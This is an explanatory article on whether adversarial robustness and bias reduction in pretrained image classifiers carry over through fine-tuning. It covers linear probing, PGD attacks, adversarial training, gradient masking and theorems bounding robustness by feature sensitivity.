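# Does adversarial robustness survive fine-tuning, and does fairness?

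## What is being transferred, and what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on a large dataset and training it further for a new task. The original network is called the pretrained model (or source model), and the new task is called the downstream task. People fine-tune mainly because downstream data are scarce. A hospital with two thousand labelled scans can hardly train a good image classifier from scratch, but it can fine-tune a network already trained on a million photographs.

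A fine-tuned network keeps much of the pretrained one, including properties that nobody chose it for. A pretrained model may be easy to fool with tiny changes to its input, or unusually hard to fool. It may also make more errors on some groups of people than on others. Researchers in two mostly separate fields, adversarial robustness and fairness, have asked whether such properties survive fine-tuning.

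### The head and the feature extractor

A classifier splits into two parts:

f(x) = W g(x)

Here x is the input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values. The feature extractor g, or encoder, is every layer except the last. It turns x into a list of numbers called the features, or representation. The head W is a matrix that turns the features into one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. In a ResNet-50, a common image network with about 25 million weights, g produces 2,048 features, so a head for 100 classes has roughly 2,048 × 100 weights, under one percent of the network.

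A new task usually has its own classes, so developers replace the old head with a new one. Adaptation methods differ in what they do to g. Linear probing keeps g frozen and trains only W; *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) calls this fixed-feature transfer. Full fine-tuning trains W and all of g, starting from the pretrained weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of added or selected weights and leaves the rest unchanged. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a Stanford report on large pretrained models, gives adapters and prompt tuning as examples. Adapters are small layers inserted into the network, while prompt tuning learns a few vectors that go in front of the input text.

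What survives depends heavily on the fine-tuning method, so a result obtained with one method need not hold for another. Linear probing leaves g unchanged, so an attacked image produces exactly the features it would have produced in the pretrained model, and only W can improve or worsen the outcome. Full fine-tuning can change g, and enough training on enough data could in principle overwrite it altogether. How much g changes depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the data.

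### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model errs. To find one, the attacker holds the weights fixed and solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the correct label, δ is the perturbation and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives y a lower probability. Without the limit ε the attacker could simply replace the picture with a different one. The most common way of measuring δ, the ℓ∞ norm, takes the largest change to any single pixel value; the ℓ2 norm takes the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which means that each colour value may move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. On ImageNet, the much larger collection from which many pretrained image models come, it is 4/255.

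Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The two can differ widely in a standard model, meaning one trained in the ordinary way. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a standard network with 95.01% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy.

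The attack behind that figure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made central to the field.

1. Start from x plus random noise within the limit ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, its sign tells the attacker whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
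3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back to the limit any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, perhaps 20 or 100 times. If time allows, start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

Each round computes x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where Π is the projection. The attacker increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, so the method is called gradient descent. The fast gradient sign method is an older and weaker attack that takes a single step of size ε without the random start.

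Mądry and colleagues trusted PGD because, when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the runs ended in different places but at nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This was reasonable for the networks they examined, but it fails for networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

### Adversarial training and its costs

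Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. Mądry and colleagues write its goal as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for all the weights. For each batch of training images the developer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the originals. The result is a robust model, though "robust" here is relative. Such a network has 87.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Shafahi and colleagues, and 45.84% robust accuracy.

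Every PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training against a K-step attack takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. In the same tests, seven-step adversarial training took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training took 780. Shafahi and colleagues cut the adversarial training time to 785 minutes by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. A year later, Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, using a single attack step from a random start. Their method can lead to "catastrophic overfitting", in which the model abruptly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack it trains on.

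So computing time is less of an obstacle than it was in 2017, at least for small images, but robust models still have lower clean accuracy and need a large training set. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with standard ones. Where a figure existed for a standard model of exactly the same architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was 4 to 14 percentage points lower on average, depending on the benchmark. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best standard model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) points out that robustness suffers when the training set is small, and that a small training set is the usual reason for fine-tuning. This makes it appealing to inherit robustness from a pretrained model whose developers had the data and computing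 power.

### How a weak attack flatters a model

When PGD finds no adversarial example, either none exists or PGD failed to find one. Both cases count as robust, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how rescaling a classifier's scores can make PGD fail. Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 leaves the predictions unchanged, because the highest score is still the highest. But the probability assigned to the predicted class is now so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. PGD then has no gradient to follow and finds no adversarial example, although the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all entries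 of its gradient were zero, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

The general name for this is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, but adversarial training held up. They also listed warning signs. The gradients are probably misleading if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if an attack without access to the gradients beats one with access, or if a larger ε brings no more successes.

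AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in response, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth uses no gradients. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so people testing their own defence cannot weaken the attack, accidentally or deliberately, by choosing poor ones. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

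It is still the accepted test in 2026, and Bunzel uses it for all robust accuracies. But Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum, and gradient masking still occurs. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, cites work from 2025 showing that even TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. Many older transfer experiments used only PGD with 20 steps, so their robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high. The differences they found between models under the same attack are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

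### Bias and how to measure it

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) distinguish two of the many kinds of bias, using image models. A spurious correlation is a link between a label and an irrelevant attribute that holds in the training data but not in general. If women in a set of face photographs are labeled "eyebags" more often than men, a model may learn to use gender as a clue and predict eyebags for women who have none. Under-representation means the training data contain few examples of some group, so the model does worse on it. Most photographs in ImageNet, for example, come from the Global North.

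The usual measures compare error rates between groups. Write y for the true label, ŷ for the prediction and a for the group:

- true positive rate: P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a)
- false positive rate: P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, a)
- rate of positive predictions: P(ŷ = 1 | a)

A classifier that guesses occupations from biographies has a gap in true positive rates if it recognises male surgeons more reliably than female ones. A hate-speech filter has a gap in false positive rates if it flags harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" more often than other harmless sentences. Most papers report the difference between groups, but some report a ratio. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), for example, divides the true positive rate for "she" biographies by the rate for "he" biographies.

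Equalized odds means that groups have equal true and false positive rates, and demographic parity means that they have equal rates of positive predictions. These can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group have the positive label and 30 of 100 in another. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, but its rates of positive predictions differ by 30 percentage points, and closing that gap would require it to misclassify some people.

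Robustness and fairness also differ in what researchers can measure before a downstream task exists. How far a small perturbation moves the features is a property of g alone, so they can measure it at that stage. Measuring group gaps in predictions requires a head, and two of the three gaps also require true labels. To measure upstream bias, the bias of the pretrained model itself, researchers must therefore use a proxy, such as how strongly a language model associates "nurse" with "she". Whether the proxy predicts downstream bias, the bias of the adapted model on its task, has to be tested empirically.

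### Three meanings of "transfer"

Papers on these subjects use "transfer" for at least three different findings.

A flaw of the pretrained model may persist after fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues call this bias transfer, and Steed and colleagues call the corresponding claim about language models the bias transfer hypothesis. The natural test is to fine-tune a biased and an unbiased pretrained model on the same downstream data and compare the results.

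A fix made in the pretrained model may persist through fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reduce a model's bias, discard its head, fine-tune the encoder on a new task without further bias mitigation, and check whether the result is less biased than it would have been without the initial fix. The first robustness-transfer experiments, by Shafahi and colleagues, have the same design. Their downstream training uses only unaltered images, so any robustness in the final model must come from the pretrained one.

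The pretrained model may instead only make the fix easier to train again. In this case, the developer also uses adversarial training on the downstream task, and the benefit of starting with a robust model is higher robust accuracy at the end. That is useful, but it does not show that any robustness would have survived ordinary fine-tuning.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. In particular, a flaw can persist even though removing it beforehand does little good, because the downstream data may contain the same bias and teach it to the model afresh. (None of this concerns the "transferability" of adversarial examples, where an image crafted to fool one network also fools another.)

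### Why a lasting fix would be worth having

The fairness question attracts interest largely because a few organisations now train large AI models and very many others adapt them. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that any flaws in such a model are "blindly inherited by all adapted models". They expected the pretrained model's internal properties to determine many of the harms users experience, since adaptation is meant to be light.

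They saw an opportunity for security in the same arrangement. Citing experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, they suggested that a shared model could serve as a "choke point", where one provider's defence against adversarial examples protects every application built on the model. On fairness, they predicted that biases would spread but did not promise that corrections would. They judged existing methods for reducing intrinsic bias, the bias inside the pretrained model, to be "brittle or ineffectual", and added that one can only tell whether such a method has reduced harm by observing the deployed applications.

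Jin and colleagues had already described the work that a lasting bias correction would spare teams that fine-tune models. A team that reduces bias during its own fine-tuning has to choose a fairness measure suited to its task and add a training objective. It may also have to label its data for sensitive attributes such as dialect, or collect demographic information about its users. It must then repeat much of this for the next task, and many teams have neither the data nor the staff to do so. If the correction survived ordinary fine-tuning, the provider of the pretrained model could make it once.

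## Training a new classifier on frozen robust features

Inherited robustness is easiest to study with linear probing, because the finished classifier keeps the adversarially trained feature extractor unchanged. Earlier work had started from a robust model and then added more adversarial training on the new task. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues ran the first detailed linear probing experiments to see how robust a model could be on the new task without that second round of adversarial training, which takes a lot of compute.

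### Which layers make a network robust

Before changing the task, they tested which layers an adversarially trained network's robustness depends on. They used two such networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes instead of ten. Under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network had 45.84% robust accuracy and the CIFAR-100 network had 22.76%. Both were Wide ResNets, a variant of the ResNet with more features per layer, and they divided each into 17 blocks.

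1. Reset the last k blocks to random weights, starting with k = 1.
2. Retrain only those blocks, on clean images from the original task, for 20,000 steps.
3. Attack the result with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.
4. Increase k and repeat, until the whole network has been reset.

When k, the number of retrained blocks, was small, robust accuracy rose slightly, to about 46% on CIFAR-10 and almost 25% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255. As more blocks were retrained, it dropped suddenly and ended at or near zero.

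Robustness survives resetting the head, so it does not depend on the head's adversarially trained weights, and the features must be hard to disturb. An attack that changes the features by g(x + δ) − g(x) changes the linear head's scores by W times that amount, so a small shift in the features changes the scores only slightly unless W contains large weights (theorems proved later turn this into a bound). The collapse at larger k suggests that robust early layers are not enough. Layers trained on clean images can apparently amplify the small disturbances that the early layers let through.

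*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022), however, describes a later experiment with the simplest version of this procedure, which trains a new linear head on clean images while the robust extractor stays frozen. Clean accuracy rose noticeably, but robust accuracy fell by even more. The paper's explanation is that some features of a robust network are less robust than others, so the outcome depends on which combinations of them the head uses. This seems right to me as far as it goes, because training on clean images does not penalize a head for using the fragile features.

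### From one CIFAR task to another

Shafahi and colleagues then changed the task. They froze each feature extractor, trained a new head on clean images of the target task, and attacked the resulting model with 20-step PGD. The last column gives the clean accuracy they got when they transferred from a standard source model. Robust accuracy in those transfers was never above 0.05%.

| Source → target | ε | Clean accuracy, robust source | Robust accuracy, robust source | Clean accuracy, standard source |
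|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 83.05% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 → same half | 8/255 | 64.96% | 25.16% | 80.20% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 → other half | 8/255 | 58.48% | 15.86% | 71.44% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 49.66% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 90.49% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 72.84% |

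In the first row, a robust source gives 17.70% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 and a standard source gives 0%. The new classifier therefore inherits some robustness, but not much, since giving every CIFAR-10 image the same label would be right 10% of the time, with or without an attack. Clean accuracy is also 11 percentage points lower with the robust source, which is why Shafahi and colleagues then tried updating all the layers.

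Robust accuracies on different tasks are hard to compare because a model cannot be robustly right about an image it already gets wrong. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correct predictions that survive the attack. At ε = 8/255, that share is 38% for the CIFAR-100 source model on its own task and 25% after transfer to CIFAR-10. It is 53% for a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The transferred classifier is therefore more fragile than its source, even though it chooses among ten classes instead of a hundred.

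Shafahi and colleagues divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at random into two sets of 50 and adversarially trained a network on one set. They then trained a new head on the frozen features twice, once for the same 50 classes and once for the other 50. Both sets have the same number of classes and their images come from the same collection, so only the classes differ. Changing the classes lowered robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 25.16% to 15.86%, a loss of more than a third.

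They also averaged the two results, getting 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy, and concluded that transfer matches adversarial training on all of CIFAR-100, which gave 59.87% and 22.76% (all at ε = 8/255). This comparison unfairly favors transfer, because each transferred classifier chooses among only 50 classes instead of 100, which is easier, and one of them classifies the same classes its source model was adversarially trained on.

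Moving from a simple task to a harder one causes a different problem. Even a standard CIFAR-10 source reaches only 49.66% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 78.84% for a standard network trained on CIFAR-100 directly. Features that separate ten classes evidently omit much of what a classifier needs to separate a hundred. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) reports the same problem for robustness to image corruptions such as blur and noise, which is distinct from adversarial robustness. A linear head on a small network trained to resist corruptions on CIFAR-10 classified 10.95% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, counting clean and corrupted images together, compared with 51.31% for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100.

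### From ImageNet to CIFAR

In practice, developers are more likely to start from an ImageNet model, so Shafahi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet. They lowered the perturbation limit to ε = 5/255 because robust ImageNet models withstand only smaller perturbations than robust CIFAR models do. The source model had 59.05% clean accuracy on ImageNet and about 27% robust accuracy at that ε. They enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels before feeding them to the model.

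For comparison, they adversarially trained the same architecture from scratch on the enlarged CIFAR images, again with ε = 5/255. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model reached 82.00% clean and 53.11% robust accuracy, while the transferred classifier reached 88.33% and 22.66%. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training gave 59.90% and 29.54%, and transfer gave 68.88% and 15.21%. Clean accuracy was six to nine points higher with transfer, but robust accuracy was roughly half as high.

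Shafahi and colleagues emphasised that the CIFAR-10 classifier keeps most of the source's 27% accuracy under attack. The loss looks larger when measured by the share of correct predictions that survive the attack, which at ε = 5/255 is about 46% for the source on ImageNet and 26% for the classifier on CIFAR-10. The more attractive result is that using the robust ImageNet source instead of the standard one lowered clean accuracy by only two points on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Someone already planning to use linear probing on ImageNet features could accept that small loss to get some robustness instead of none.

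### When there are few images

Those comparisons use the full CIFAR training sets, with 50,000 images each, which is far more than many fine-tuning projects have. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cut CIFAR-100 down to between 250 and 5 images per class and compared three ways of getting a robust classifier, all at ε = 5/255:

- adversarial training from scratch on the small dataset
- adversarial fine-tuning, which starts from the robust ImageNet model and trains on adversarial examples of the new task
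- a new head on the frozen features of the same ImageNet model, trained on clean images

With very few images per class, frozen features gave the highest clean and robust accuracy. As the number of images grew, adversarial fine-tuning overtook them on robust accuracy but never on clean accuracy. Training from scratch did worse than adversarial fine-tuning on both measures. In tests on small subsets of CIFAR-10, frozen features again did better when data were scarce.

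This is consistent with adversarial training's need for large datasets. Five images per class give only 500 training images, and with so little new data, keeping the extractor intact helps more than adapting it. Training on frozen features was also about three times faster, because adversarial fine-tuning ran a three-step PGD attack on every batch. A stronger attack during fine-tuning might have changed the point at which the two methods perform equally well, but it would also have taken more compute.

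### Extra layers and a misleading attack

A linear head on the frozen robust ImageNet features could fit only 88.84% of the CIFAR-100 training images because it has so few weights. Shafahi and colleagues tried to raise clean accuracy by replacing it with larger classifiers that had one or more hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each. One hidden layer was enough to fit every training image, but accuracy on new images did not improve.

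However, robust accuracy under PGD went up with each added layer. More surprisingly, it also went up when the features came from a standard ImageNet model, although nothing in that training should have produced any robustness. With those features, robust accuracy at ε = 5/255 was 0.03% with one hidden layer, 0.09% with two, 0.31% with three and 6.61% with five.

The researchers suspected gradient masking, since fitting the training data perfectly can affect the gradient in the same way as multiplying all the scores by a large constant. They switched to the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, whose loss compares the class scores without first converting them to probabilities. For classifiers built on the standard source model's features, 20 steps of this attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.00% at ε = 5/255. The classifiers built on robust features kept their robustness regardless of how many layers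 they had.

This is better evidence for robust features than the PGD figures alone, because it rules out one obvious way those figures could have been misleading. It fits the layer test less neatly than it first appears, since retraining many blocks on clean images destroyed the robustness in that test, while adding several new layers did no harm here. The difference is that the new layers sit on top of a complete robust extractor, whereas the layer test replaced part of the extractor.

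Shafahi and colleagues also plotted the loss gradient, which shows how an attacker would change each pixel. With a robust source, the gradients resembled objects from the attack's target class, even though the source had been trained for robustness on a different dataset. With a standard source, they had no recognizable shape. The researchers speculated from this that a robust extractor filters out irrelevant parts of an image. The plots are suggestive, but they don't measure how often attacks still succeed.

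### Newer sources and stronger attacks

The 2019 experiments predate AutoAttack, and their source models are weak by later standards. Better source models make a large difference. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) repeated the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with a newer robust Wide ResNet. At ε = 8/255 they measured 42.2% robust accuracy, more than twice the earlier 17.70%, with almost the same clean accuracy (70.9%). Robust accuracy was 18.4% even at ε = 16/255, and 6.6% at ε = 24/255. These figures also come from 20-step PGD, not AutoAttack.

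Nern and colleagues' results varied much more across datasets when the source was a robust ImageNet model. At a very small perturbation (ε = 1/255), robust accuracy on Intel Image, a set of landscape and building photographs, was 85.3%, compared with a clean accuracy of 91.2%. Robust accuracy was 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny greyscale pictures of clothing. They attribute the failures to the shift from ImageNet photographs to low-resolution images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels.

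The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to reconcile with the 22.66% that Shafahi and colleagues found at ε = 5/255, since a perturbation five times larger should do more damage. The two groups used different networks, enlargement and attack settings, and it is unclear which difference matters most. At the least, the source dataset and a good robustness score on it are not enough to predict how much robustness will carry over to a new task.

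Zhao and Bagchi (2025) report AutoAttack figures for frozen features in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* They started from a Swin transformer, a newer type of image network, adversarially trained on ImageNet. They froze the extractor and, unlike Shafahi and colleagues, trained the new head on adversarial examples, so the head could learn to prefer the more robust features.

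| Target task | ε | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs (dog breeds) | 4/255 | 68.96% | 52.8% |
| Stanford Dogs | 8/255 | 34.15% | 26.3% |
| Oxford Flowers (flower species) | 4/255 | 62.37% | 49.3% |
| Oxford Flowers | 8/255 | 41.63% | 32.8% |

AutoAttack, run on 1,000 test images per dataset, removes a little over a fifth of the robust accuracy in every row, so much of the robustness is real, at least on these tasks. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, which makes that task about as close to the source task as a new one can be. Zhao and Bagchi nonetheless hold that high robustness on a new task requires adversarial training on that task.

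A broader benchmark, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), also trained heads adversarially on many frozen networks. The top eight entries by Borda count, a voting method that adds up each entry's placings, all used networks adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. By total score, the same eight entries rank from first to 53rd, so the advantage of adversarial pretraining depends considerably on the ranking method.

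Networks without adversarial training also differ in fragility, and linear probing seems to preserve those differences. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares ResNets, most of them pretrained without labels. Those that lost the least accuracy under attack on ImageNet also tended to lose the least under attack on other tasks after linear probing.

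*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports strong robustness on CIFAR-10, even under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. It uses small heads trained on the frozen features of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. Extracting these features requires adding random noise to the image first, so a gradient that an attacker computes for one draw of the noise may not work for the next. This can make the classifier look more robust than it is.

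Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, repeated the evaluation with an attack that averages the gradient over many draws, and robust accuracy dropped substantially. They also trained a linear head on diffusion features with the noise held fixed. This classifier was more robust to small perturbations than a standard network, but much less robust than an adversarially trained one.

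## How the robustness of features bounds the robustness of a classifier

Nern and colleagues used linear probing to adapt a robust model to new tasks, and got 42.2% robust accuracy on one and 0% on another. They also proved two theorems that partly explain the difference. Both theorems apply to any classifier of the form f(x) = W g(x), however W and g were trained, and both rely on how far an attacker can move the features g(x).

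### The adversarial sensitivity score

For one image x, write

s(x) = max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here s(x) is the largest Euclidean distance between the features of the original image x and those of an attacked version. The adversarial sensitivity score S is the average of s(x) over a set of images. Computing S requires only images from the new task, without labels or a head. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, proposed a family of label-free measures like this, and none of the encoders they compared outperformed all the others.

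Nern and colleagues estimate s(x) with 20 steps of PGD, used here to move the features as far as possible rather than to raise the loss. PGD may not find the largest possible change, so the measured score may be lower than the true one.

The score also depends on the scale of the features, which is arbitrary. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten gives the same classifier with ten times the score. Comparing one network's scores on different sets of images is therefore safer than comparing scores between networks.

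### Theorem 1 limits the increase in loss

With probability at least 1 − ρ over the choice of n test images,

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ C · M(W) · S + B · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

Here S is the sensitivity score on those n images. M(W) measures the size of the head's weights. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, it is the length of the longest row of W. C is the loss function's Lipschitz constant, the most the loss can change per unit of change in the class scores. B is an upper limit on the loss.

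The proof takes four steps.

1. Class i's score is the dot product of Wᵢ, its row of the head, with the features. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a feature shift of length s(x) changes that score by at most ‖Wᵢ‖ · s(x). So no class score changes by more than M(W) · s(x).
2. Cross-entropy equals −f_y + ln Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), where f_y is the correct class's score. If no score changes by more than t, each of the two terms changes by at most t, and the loss changes by at most 2t. Hence C = 2.
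3. Averaging over the n images gives a gap of at most 2 · M(W) · S on those images.
4. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over n independent images can stray from the average over all possible images. This adds the last term.

The last term is small for a large test set. With 10,000 images and ρ = 5%, it is about 0.014 times B, but it requires images that were not used to train the classifier. In their experiments, Nern and colleagues avoid the term by comparing both sides of the inequality on the same images.

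For CIFAR-100 features with a head trained on CIFAR-10, the longest row of W had length 4.4 and the score was 0.98, so the loss could rise by at most 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 ≈ 8.6. The attack raised it by 0.74. The inequality held in all six combinations of source model and new task tested, but the limit was 12 to 55 times the measured increase.

Much of this slack comes from step 2. The loss approaches its steepest slope only when the model gives the correct class almost no probability. When the model is confident and correct, a small change in the scores hardly affects the loss. Step 1 also adds slack, because it assumes that the largest possible feature shift points along a row of W.

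The theorem also covers regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Nern and colleagues pretrained small networks to predict the orientation of a simple shape, then trained new heads to predict its size, orientation and position. At an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, the adversarially trained network scored 2.29, the standard network 23.80 and an untrained network 29.25. Relative to the size of the head, the loss rose by at most 0.10 with the robust features and by at least 1.20 with the standard ones. This comparison is cleaner than the image classification tests because the three networks have the same architecture and were tested with the same attack.

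### Theorem 2 protects individual predictions

A small rise in average loss could still hide many changed predictions. Theorem 2 is about one image at a time. If the model predicts class y for x, no perturbation within ε can change that prediction as long as, for every other class j,

s(x) < ( f(x)_y − f(x)_j ) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

The numerator is the score margin, meaning how far y leads j. The denominator is the distance between the two classes' weight vectors.

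The condition follows from y's lead over j, which is (W_y − W_j) · g(x). An attack changes this lead by (W_y − W_j) · (g(x + δ) − g(x)), which by Cauchy-Schwarz is at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ · s(x). Class j can overtake y only if the change is at least as large as the original lead. Dividing the lead and the bound on the change by ‖W_y − W_j‖ gives the condition.

Suppose the score of class y is 3 higher than that of another class, and their weight vectors are 1.5 apart. The other class's score cannot reach y's if the features move by less than 3 / 1.5 = 2. But a third class whose score is 4 below y's, and whose weight vector is 5 away, could tie with y after a shift of only 4 / 5 = 0.8. The condition therefore has to hold for every class, not just the one with the second-highest score.

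The right-hand side is the distance from the image's features to the boundary between y and j. Theorem 2 therefore cannot be improved for an attacker who can move the features in any direction. Real attackers change pixels, and many feature shifts of the same length may be impossible to produce that way.

CIFAR-100 features had a measured average shift of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 images, and ImageNet features had an average of 15.7. A prediction that tolerates a shift of 2 would be safe at 0.98 but would have no guarantee at 15.7. This is only an illustration, because the theorem needs the shift for the particular image and these are averages over many. The two networks also have different feature scales, and Nern and colleagues attacked them with different values of ε.

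The prediction may be wrong even where the condition holds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, stresses that this kind of certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and that a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong on nearby inputs.

### How many images the guarantee covers

Nern and colleagues checked whether test images from three new tasks met the condition of Theorem 2. The last column gives the share that did.

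| Source → target | ε | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 8/255 | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 8/255 | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 1/255 | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
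| ImageNet → Intel Image | 1/255 | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, as the theorem requires. But many others withstood it too. On CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 features, the condition accounts for less than a third of the robust accuracy, and with ImageNet features for almost none of it. The guarantee is sound but loose. (The shares themselves are somewhat unsteady. A repeat in the paper's appendix found 11.3% instead of 13.4% for the first row, and 4.6% instead of 10.1% for the second.)

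These percentages are less sound than the theorem because PGD can underestimate s(x). A stronger attack might find larger feature shifts and show that fewer images meet the condition. Certifying an image for a real application would require an upper bound on s(x), which an attack cannot provide.

Rows of the table with different values of ε are not directly comparable. The 85.3% for ImageNet features on Intel Image is about twice the 42.2% in the first row, but the attacker in the first row could change each pixel value eight times as much. Nern and colleagues chose the smaller limit for the ImageNet model because enlarging small images to 256 × 256 creates constant blocks of pixels. None of the ImageNet rows can be compared with results at larger limits, such as the usual 4/255.

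### What the score predicts

Nern and colleagues suggest computing the score on both the pretraining images and unlabelled images from the new task. Robustness will probably survive linear probing if the two scores are similarly small, but probably not if the second is much larger. The robust ImageNet model scored 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, and robust accuracy fell in the same order.

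They attributed this to distribution shift, the mismatch between old and new images, and tested this by corrupting CIFAR-100 images and training a new head on the features of the robust CIFAR-100 model. Under the heaviest zoom blur, the score rose from 0.84 to 1.20 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%. Heavy random noise raised the score only to 0.95 and lowered robust accuracy to 40.9%. Clean accuracy fell less, by under four percentage points in both cases.

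The score is only a rough guide to a classifier's robustness, though. CIFAR-100 features score twice as high on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet a larger share of correct predictions stays correct under attack on Fashion-MNIST (67% compared with 60%). This is unsurprising given Theorem 2, because robustness depends on the margins as well as the feature shifts, and an easy task can have wide margins.

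Image size gives a more striking example. Robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 rose from 16% to 57% when Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128 × 128 pixels for the ImageNet model instead of 256 × 256. The score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, and the share of images that met the condition stayed at or below 0.2%. One likely reason for the rise in robust accuracy is that a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change but adds no information about the object. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%, and was 64% at 64 × 64 pixels. A developer could easily mistake the effect of such a preprocessing choice for a property of the pretrained model.

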